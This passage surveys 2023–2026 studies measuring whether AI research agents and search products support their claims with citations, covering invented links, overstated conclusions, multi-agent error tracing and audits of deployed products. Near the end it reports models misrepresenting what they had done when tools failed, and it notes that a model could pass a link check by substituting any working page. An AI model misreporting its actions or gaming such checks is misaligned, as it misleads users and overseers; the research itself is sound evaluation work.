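Jung and colleagues define precision as the share of an answer's facts that the Cochrane review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. An answer with 20 facts, 12 supported and two contradicted, has a precision of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Recall is the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the answer covers. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

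With the reviews hidden, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest score in the main test, 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol later scored 0.411. When o3-deep-research could open the reviews, it scored 0.508. The Cochrane conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, so the scoring method accounts for little of the systems' shortfall. The rest includes omissions and reasonable differences of emphasis as well as errors.

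The share of answers with a contradicted fact is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. It agreed with two doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, which was on 69% of facts. The set used to test it contained only 19 contradicted facts. An answer can contain dozens of facts, so, as with memos, a small error rate per fact can affect many answers. If every answer had 30 facts, all correct, and the judge wrongly called 2% of them contradicted, it would find a contradiction in about 45% of answers.

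Three products already in use did little better, even though nothing stopped them from opening the reviews. The judge found at least one contradicted fact in 51% of answers from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, 56% from Google's AI Overview and 59% from its AI Mode. Hiding the reviews therefore cannot be the only reason for the contradictions.

The researchers checked 20 logs to see whether the sources the models had read supported their answers, and found errors in combining the evidence in 18. Some models overstated the certainty of evidence described in their sources as "very uncertain". Others gave effect sizes (the measured benefit or harm of a treatment) that appeared in none of the documents they had retrieved. A verifier with the same logs could flag those numbers without knowing what Cochrane concluded.

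## Experiments on reports written from the open web

When a model can search the whole web, nobody can list its permitted sources in advance, so a verifier has to start from the links in the report. The linked pages can change, move behind a paywall or disappear before anyone checks them. *DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving research agents a saved collection of web pages to search. Commercial research agents work on the live web, so a verifier of their reports must first check whether the cited pages exist.

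### Invented links and dead links

A link can fail because its page has gone or because the model made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguish the two using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Their program requests each page and, if the request fails, searches the archive for a copy from any date. They call the link stale if there is a copy, since the page once existed, and hallucinated if there is none, since the model probably invented the address.

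They tested reports that another team had collected from ten models for DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of 100 research tasks. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each model's links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% appeared to be invented. These are the results for six of the ten:

| Model | Links | Invented | Stale | All failed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
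| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with web search. Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, accounts for the whole difference. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than the search models did on average. Most of its failed links were stale, which suggests it had found real pages. GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI search models produced about 110 failed links in total, none of which had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models composed addresses instead of copying them from search results,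 but they could not inspect the searches. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that refused automated requests. That omission hardly matters, since only 0.3% of 383 such pages were dead when the researchers opened them in a real browser. Gaps in the archive matter more, and they raise the rates, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented. The program also counted failed connections as dead links, but about half of the 65 that the researchers reopened led to working sites. The true share of invented links could therefore be lower than the reported one.

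Newer models had similar failure rates on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in 32 fields. The share of failed links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. However, these links came from the data that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers, so the rates may reflect outdated search indexes more than the models' own citations.

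Checking links takes little effort, and models can use the results to correct themselves. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because sites blocked it, but a browser check of 600 of these links suggested that about nine in ten lead to working sites.

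The comparison may overstate the tool's benefit. GPT-5.1 had 46 links per question in the original run and 11 with the tool, so the links counted in the two runs may not be of the same kind. The tool also depends on the model acting on its reports. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A model can also pass the check by replacing an invented link with a link to any page that loads, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

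### Working links beside unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested support as well as links. They had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Ordinary software then split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its link and downloaded the page. Each pair received three scores, for whether the page loaded, whether it was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two. These are the results for eight of the models:

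| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

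For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check, a flag rate of 23% to 61%. The three open-weight models often failed to produce a report with citations, and one of them, Pixtral Large, succeeded in only 17% of attempts. Onweller and colleagues give the total number of questions as 130, but the published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each model was probably tested on 30. In that case, Pixtral's scores come from only five reports.

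The scoring rules probably explain part of the flag rate. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and a single link at the end, to a trial that supports only the last sentence. The software pairs the link with each sentence, and three of the four pairs fail. If it had scored only the sentence with the link, the whole paragraph would have passed. It is reasonable to count the three earlier sentences because they lack a source, but some may be common knowledge or the writer's own reasoning. The rule also favours models that put a link after every sentence over models that put one at the end of each paragraph, so the ranking may partly reflect link placement.

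The judge had to fail a citation if the page contradicted the sentence, did not contain the fact or left the matter uncertain. The flag rate therefore includes both false claims and true claims with the wrong link, and Onweller and colleagues do not separate them.

It is also unclear how much of each page the judge received. It received only 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, when judging the topic, but the researchers do not give a limit for the fact check. If the same limit applied, the judge would have rejected many facts that appear further down a long page. Huang and colleagues' tests showed that verifiers working from short search excerpts can wrongly flag about 60% of supported claims.

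The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but did not name the judge model or report how often they agreed with it, so nobody can correct the flag rates for the judge's mistakes. A working link to a page on the right topic does not guarantee that the page supports the claim, but the true share of unsupported citations could be well below the flag rate.

### Accuracy as the number of searches rises

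Onweller and colleagues also changed how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for each report. The share of citations that passed the fact check fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
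| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues summarise this as a fall of about 42%, the average of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude. At every setting, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. They attribute the decline to information overload, which makes a model more likely to confuse facts from different sources.

The size of the decline is uncertain because the paper does not give the number of citations at each setting. A report based on two tool calls may have very few citations. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6% would match 11 correct citations out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be four out of five. The results also fit poorly with the main test, in which the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in that test, higher than it scored in this one at any setting of 10 or more calls.

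Longer searches may also produce longer reports in which each link must cover more uncited sentences. The scoring rule would then lower the score even if the model understood its sources equally well. Still, both models' scores declined, and Claude's fell fairly steadily, so the downward trend is believable even though the numbers are imprecise.

### Which agent introduced the error

Many research systems divide the work among agents. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarises their content, a researcher turns this into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this process to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. They traced errors through AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May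 2026.

Their method compares each agent's sentences only with the material that the agent received, and it assumes that this material was correct. An agent that faithfully repeats another agent's mistake therefore passes. A sentence can fail in four ways:

- *Hallucination*: the agent's input does not fully support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of material that had no citation.
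- *Uncited output*: the input had the necessary citations, but the agent's sentence has none.
- *Insufficient citations*: the sentence has a citation but lacks another that it needs.

"Hallucination" here includes overstated claims, because a claim with only partial support counts as a failure. In an example of uncited output, AI-Q's researcher wrote that the investment company Berkshire Hathaway planned to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price, and cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The orchestrator repeated the claim but left out the link. In an example of insufficient citations, the researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents.

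A language model, GPT-5 mini, classifies each sentence in five steps:

1. It copies every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not fully support it, the label is hallucination.
2. It identifies which citations belong to each passage.
3. It removes the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the label is uncited input reliance.
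4. It identifies the sentence's own citations.
5. If there are none, the label is uncited output. Otherwise, it keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these do not support the sentence, the label is insufficient citations. If they do, the sentence passes.

Snippets copied directly from a page get a simpler test, which is whether the full page supports them. Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to 200 outputs from each agent, and these are the shares with a mistake:

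| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise each page separately and made few mistakes. AI-Q's searcher summarises all the pages found for a query together, and most of its summaries contained a mistake. Combining sources therefore seems much harder than summarising one, although the systems also use different models for this step.

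To check these labels, two annotators classified each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method gave the same label as the annotators in 76% of cases. Its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two annotators. At this level of agreement, small differences between agents mean little, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between AI-Q's snippets and its researcher's notes.

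In the final reports, citation recall (the share of sentences needing a citation that their cited sources adequately support) was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers used the pages saved in each system's logs to avoid pages that had changed or would not load. For each failed sentence, the method started with the orchestrator and worked backwards through the passages behind the sentence until it found an agent that had made an error.

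In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because the method stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. This split therefore probably understates how often faulty notes contributed to a faulty report.

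In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and some reports cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, however, hallucinations made up 95% of the final errors. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit uses a small open-weight model for every role, while the other two systems give their orchestrators stronger models. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this difference in models matters more than how each system divides the work, but they did not test that by swapping models.

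They did test two small changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with raw snippets from the pages that those notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. In the table, citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
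|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The original's recall is higher here than in the earlier test because this test used 50 questions instead of 20. Neither change noticeably affected a separate report-quality score. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so a 5-point rise could be due to chance. The gain in precision from using snippets is more convincing. Both changes require few extra resources, but the researchers did not test them together.

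### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A report can have a supporting source for every sentence and still overstate what the sources establish together. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". A model reads studies that disagree, or that apply only under certain conditions, and writes a more decisive conclusion than they justify. For example, one report covered a way for institutions to train a shared model without pooling their private data. It said the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data. Its sources show that the method reduces the problem, but performance still falls as the differences grow.

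Their tool, SmoothScore, examines only a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight of them. For each one, an agent searches every document that the report cites for supporting evidence. A second, sceptical agent searches the same documents for exceptions, conditions and contrary results. The tool groups the findings by topic so that evidence on the same point appears together. GPT-5 then decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence:

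| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion otherwise as it is |
| 3 | Change an important part, such as the scope, a comparison or the level of confidence |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material overstatement. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The largest set, ResearcherBench, has 65 questions about AI research:

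| System | Mean score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

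Across all four sets, mean scores ranged from 1.66 for Luna to 3.27 for Gemini, and the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more ranged from 23% to 93%. These figures cover only main conclusions, which are the sentences most likely to generalise, so they do not apply to all the claims in a report. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising often led to overstatement, because an agent that has to choose one tends to drop the qualifications.

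When Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same system, those that cited more documents were hardly more overstated (the correlation was 0.03). The number of documents cited therefore probably doesn't explain Gemini's high scores, even though Gemini cited about 39 per report to Luna's nine, and more documents give the sceptical agent more places to find an exception. The result also gives little support to the idea that a larger number of sources is enough to overload a model, although overstatement is not the same as failing a fact check.

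Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions themselves without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. That annotator also gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored at that level. The judge seems to exaggerate the differences between systems:

| Mean score given by | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
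|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 (the judge) | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

The annotator's scores for Luna and Gemini differed by 0.75 points, and GPT-5's differed by 1.33. The other two judge models were much stricter than GPT-5, so the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more would have been higher with either of them. But the annotator and all three judges ranked the systems in the same order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Google's own agent last. The order of these three systems is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

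### Search excerpts and full pages

Models overstate findings partly because they cite pages they have barely read. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two thirds of reports, neither model opened any pages. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily omit a study's limitations.

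Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write the reports again under different conditions. In some runs, they turned off web search and supplied the full text of the pages that the original report had cited. In others, they added instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to its evidence. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
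|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full pages with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the full pages and the instructions more than halved the share for both models, while either one alone reduced it much less. A model that has only excerpts can hedge in general terms, but it may not know which qualification is missing. The new reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and had slightly fewer main conclusions, so the models did not improve simply by writing less.

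The revised conclusions were often still useful. One original report, on how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, recommended "soft" protection of what the model had learned and ruled out freezing it permanently. Some of the cited studies had used freezing successfully, and the conclusion scored 4. The revised version, which scored 1, recommended protecting earlier learning and listed both freezing and softer methods as options.

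### Experts check reports by Kosmos

Kosmos, a system made by the company Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset, searches the scientific literature and writes reports on what it finds. It cites computer code or a publication for each statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists found 79.4% accurate, with large differences by type:

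| Type of statement | Accurate | What the scientists did |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | Tried to reproduce the result from the dataset |
| Literature | 82.1% | Searched for support in published research |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | Judged whether the interpretation followed from the report |

Synthesis statements fared worst. The scientists assumed that the results given as context for these statements were correct and judged only the inference. They still often rejected the conclusions Kosmos drew, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to make "excessively strong claims".

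In one case, Kosmos compared fats in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled with those of mice kept warm. The share of one type of fat was 0.310 in the cold mice and 0.300 in the warm ones. Kosmos took this as a sign that the brain adapts to cold in a way that might protect its cell membranes. The evaluating scientist rejected this conclusion because the difference was small and might not affect the membranes. The share in an untreated control group was 0.306, between the other two, which also weakened the case.

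The 57.9% figure is imprecise because it represents 11 of only 19 statements, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 77%. All the statements came from three reports that Kosmos's developers had selected as representative. Chance alone would still not easily produce such a wide gap between synthesis and the other types.

These percentages do not measure whether Kosmos's citations support its statements, because the scientists did not see the cited papers or the original code. A scientist could pass a literature statement after finding a different paper that supported it, even if the paper Kosmos cited did not.

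## Audits of AI assistants and search products in use

Auditors of a product have to work with the answers its users get, whereas researchers in the experiments on research reports chose the models, the questions and often the settings. Auditors send questions to the product or collect answers from its users, then check the claims against whatever sources they can see.

### Search engines in early 2023

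AI search engines once wrote about as many unsupported sentences as supported ones. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four engines that answered in prose with citations. Annotators applied the "according to" test to each sentence and its citations, and also rated each answer's usefulness:

| Engine | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Usefulness (out of 5) |
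|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| **Average** | **51.5%** | **74.5%** | **4.50** |

YouChat, which often gave no citations, lowers the first average considerably. The other three engines average 65%. Liu and colleagues also required a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", so an uncited sentence counted as unsupported no matter how well known the fact was.

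The engine with the least accurate citations was rated the most useful. The correlation between citation accuracy and rated usefulness was −0.96, but it comes from only four engines. One plausible reason is that Bing Chat, which had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness rating, often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which makes a sentence easy to support but not necessarily relevant. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

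### Google's AI Overviews

The unsupported share was much lower in a 2026 audit of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April, and Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of these with the text of the pages that each overview cited:

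| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% | The Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) |
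| No cited page addresses it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

The last three groups count as unsupported and make up 11.0% of claims. Of the overviews, 58% contained at least one such claim. The 11% is not directly comparable with the 2023 results, because Xu and colleagues checked small claims instead of sentences and let any page cited in an overview support any claim in it. Liu and colleagues accepted only the citations in the sentence itself.

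Two annotators reviewed 20 of the verifier's verdicts for each label. They agreed with all 60 flags and with 38 of the 40 passes. In both errors, the verifier had overrated the support for the claim. This is good evidence that the flags were correct given the available pages, but 40 passes are too few to measure how many unsupported claims the verifier missed. If both of the wrongly passed claims were unsupported, and the same share of all passed claims were too, the unsupported rate would be about 15%.

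The true rate could also be much lower than 11%. The researchers did not download pages from social media sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which account for 14% of the cited links. If those pages supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The verifier also raised false alarms in the climate category, which includes many weather forecasts. It flagged about half of the claims there because the weather pages had changed after Google wrote the overviews and before the researchers saved the pages. The annotators could not have noticed either problem because they judged the claims against the same saved pages.

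The verifier checked claims against the cited pages and flagged only 5% of those in the health category. The Cochrane experiment checked AI Overview answers against expert reviews, and 56% of the answers had a contradicted fact. These results do not conflict, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of answers, and they were judged against different sources.

### Two verifiers on Reddit Answers

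Reddit Answers searches comments on the discussion site Reddit and writes answers from them. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, took 2,000 claims from its answers to questions on topics such as finance, health and relationships. For each claim, they gathered three sets of evidence: the comments that the answer quoted, those it listed as sources without quoting, and the eight most similar comments from the rest of the retrieved threads.

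Two verifiers looked for support in this evidence. MiniCheck, a model designed to check claims against documents, found none for 28.8% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of claims:

| | GPT-4o-mini flags | GPT-4o-mini passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck flags | 174 | 402 | 576 |
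| MiniCheck passes | 46 | 1,378 | 1,424 |
| Total | 220 | 1,780 | 2,000 |

MiniCheck is the stricter verifier, but GPT-4o-mini flagged 46 claims that MiniCheck did not, so strictness alone does not explain their disagreement. The two also agreed less when the evidence was harder to see, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.42 on the quoted comments and 0.09 on the comments that the answer neither quoted nor listed.

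The true unsupported rate could be below 8.7%, the share of claims that both verifiers flagged, or above 31.1%, the share that at least one flagged. Those figures would be the lower and upper limits if every shared flag were right and every claim that both verifiers passed had support, but nobody labelled the claims by hand, so there is no direct evidence for either condition. Both verifiers might reject a claim whose support is in a comment they did not receive, and both might accept a comment that is merely on the same topic. If a third of the shared flags and all the flags from only one verifier were wrong, the true rate would be 5.8%. If every flag were right but 10% of the claims that both passed were unsupported, it would be 38%. The overlap is still useful for deciding what to check first, because the 174 claims in it failed two quite different tests.

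MiniCheck's published accuracy does not settle the matter. On LLM-AggreFact, the public test mentioned earlier, its balanced accuracy is 77.4%. This is the average of the catch rate *d* and the share of supported claims that it passes, 1 − *a*, where *a* is the false-alarm rate:

(d + 1 − a) / 2 = 0.774, so d − a = 0.548

Putting this into the correction formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

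u = (0.288 − a) / 0.548

The estimate is 34% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, 16% if it is 20%, and zero if it is 28.8%. A single accuracy figure is therefore consistent with very different estimates, even if the accuracy is the same on Reddit comments.

Comparisons between subject areas are somewhat more reliable. Both verifiers flagged the most claims in finance, MiniCheck 37.5% and GPT-4o-mini 13.5%. If a verifier has the same catch and false-alarm rates in every area, and it flags unsupported claims more often than supported ones, it will flag more claims in areas where more are unsupported. A strict verifier and a lenient one will then rank the areas in the same order, even though their percentages differ. The rates may not be the same in every area, since financial answers might contain more paraphrased figures that are hard for both verifiers to match. Goyal and colleagues describe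 the order of the areas as more stable than the rates but publish separate rates only for finance. GPT-4o-mini's rate for the other three areas averages about 10%, not far below its 13.5% for finance.

A claim can also pass both verifiers after losing information that a reader needs. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments but 0.06% of that in the answers. If one person wrote that disputing a bill had worked for them, the answer might present this as general advice. A verifier could find the comment and accept the claim, but the reader could not tell that it came from one person's experience.

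### Where the claims in real conversations come from

Auditors who can see only the cited pages cannot tell whether an unsupported claim came from another page the model found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses records that include those other pages. European law lets people request a copy of their personal data, and 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek requested their conversations and donated them. The researchers also sent 1,000 of the ChatGPT users' prompts to recent models through the companies' APIs.

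Judge models split the answers into claims and looked for support first in the citation next to the claim, then in the other pages the answer cited, and finally in pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. A model with web search also scored each claim from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy. The scores below are for the donated conversations:

| Where the judge found support | Share of claims | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
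|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent citation | 30–46% | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another cited page | "A substantial fraction" | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Retrieved page, not cited | 14–53% | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| Nowhere | At least 15–20% | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

The shares are ranges across products and the two kinds of test, so they do not add up to 100%. The range for uncited pages covers only ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

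A verifier that opened only the adjacent citation would have flagged 54% to 70% of the claims, while one with the full search record would have flagged perhaps a fifth. Much of the difference comes from claims whose source exists but would be hard for the reader to find. Amani and colleagues describe the adjacent citation as the most common source of support, although the 53% for uncited pages means this was not true everywhere. Grok is a likely exception, because its donated answers cited fewer than one page on average while its searches returned about 41.

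Claims with no source in the record had the lowest accuracy scores on all four products. The researchers suspect that the models wrote them from memory. For ChatGPT, the gap is too large to be chance. For Claude, the difference is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the unsupported group runs from 2.5 to 4.2. A true but obscure claim could also score low on both the support test and the accuracy test, since a model searches the web for evidence in both. To protect users' privacy, the researchers generally used a judge model from the same company as the product, so the scores are better for comparing groups of claims within one product than for comparing products.

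Three annotators assessed whether the cited pages supported the claims in only 30 examples, and the judge matched their majority verdict 93.1% of the time. The annotators agreed on 78.2% of labels, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.167. Those two figures imply that one label made up about 85% of all those they gave. A judge that always gave that label might have matched the majority about as often, so the 93.1% is weak evidence that the judge can tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

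In these conversations, only 0.3% to 2.0% of the cited links from search results appeared to be invented, depending on the product. These estimates come from a version of the archive test that Rao and colleagues had used on research reports.

### What auditors cannot see

Companies usually keep their instructions to a model private, and these can affect whether an answer has sources at all. Amani and colleagues tested this with OpenAI system prompts that other people had extracted and published. o4-mini searched the web for 634 of 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and for 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the search instructions from o4-mini only raised its searches from 140 to 169, so the model's own tendencies matter too. An auditor who sees only the answers can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. An audit of answers with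 citations would also leave out most of GPT-5.3-chat's answers, but fewer from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched for 825 of the same prompts.

The product may have used evidence beyond the visible sources. Xu and colleagues think Google took its weather figures from a live data feed, which would explain why the cited pages did not contain them. Even the donated records omit the model's hidden reasoning and what it learned in training, so a claim with no source in the record might come from training or from a passage that the judge overlooked.

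A product may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Goyal and colleagues put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times each, about five hours apart. Two runs used exactly the same posts 42% of the time for questions from large communities and 25% of the time for questions from smaller ones. When the posts were the same, the answers were nearly always the same, so most of the variation came from the search. The claim check covered only one run, and another run could have produced different claims from different comments.

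Companies can change the model, its instructions or the search index at any time, so an auditor has to repeat the whole test to find out whether the old rate still applies. Xu and colleagues tested Google from one location in the United States over 40 days, so their results may not apply elsewhere or after an update.

### Developers' tests on realistic requests

Developers know their own instructions and have records of what people ask, so they can test a model before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document published with the model, describes a test on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access lists the factual claims in each response and looks for minor and major errors. OpenAI then reports the share of claims with any error and the share of responses with at least one major error. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on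 ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, contains these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made far fewer errors than o3 while giving almost as many correct claims, so it did not improve simply by saying less. The 4.5% can't be compared with the 11% for AI Overviews because this test measures false claims, not unsupported ones.

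People who judged the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. This is plausible because unaided specialists often misjudged claims in the tests of human labels. But a disagreement rate of 25% is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, and OpenAI does not publish the grader's catch rate or false-alarm rate. The comparison between models is more reliable than either model's error rate, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on both models.

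The choice of questions matters even more than the choice of grader. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of SimpleQA's short factual questions. OpenAI also tested models with missing sources. When it disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, 61% of o3's responses and 11% of GPT-5 Thinking's misrepresented what the model had done or knew. When it removed the images from questions about charts, the rates were 87% and 9%.

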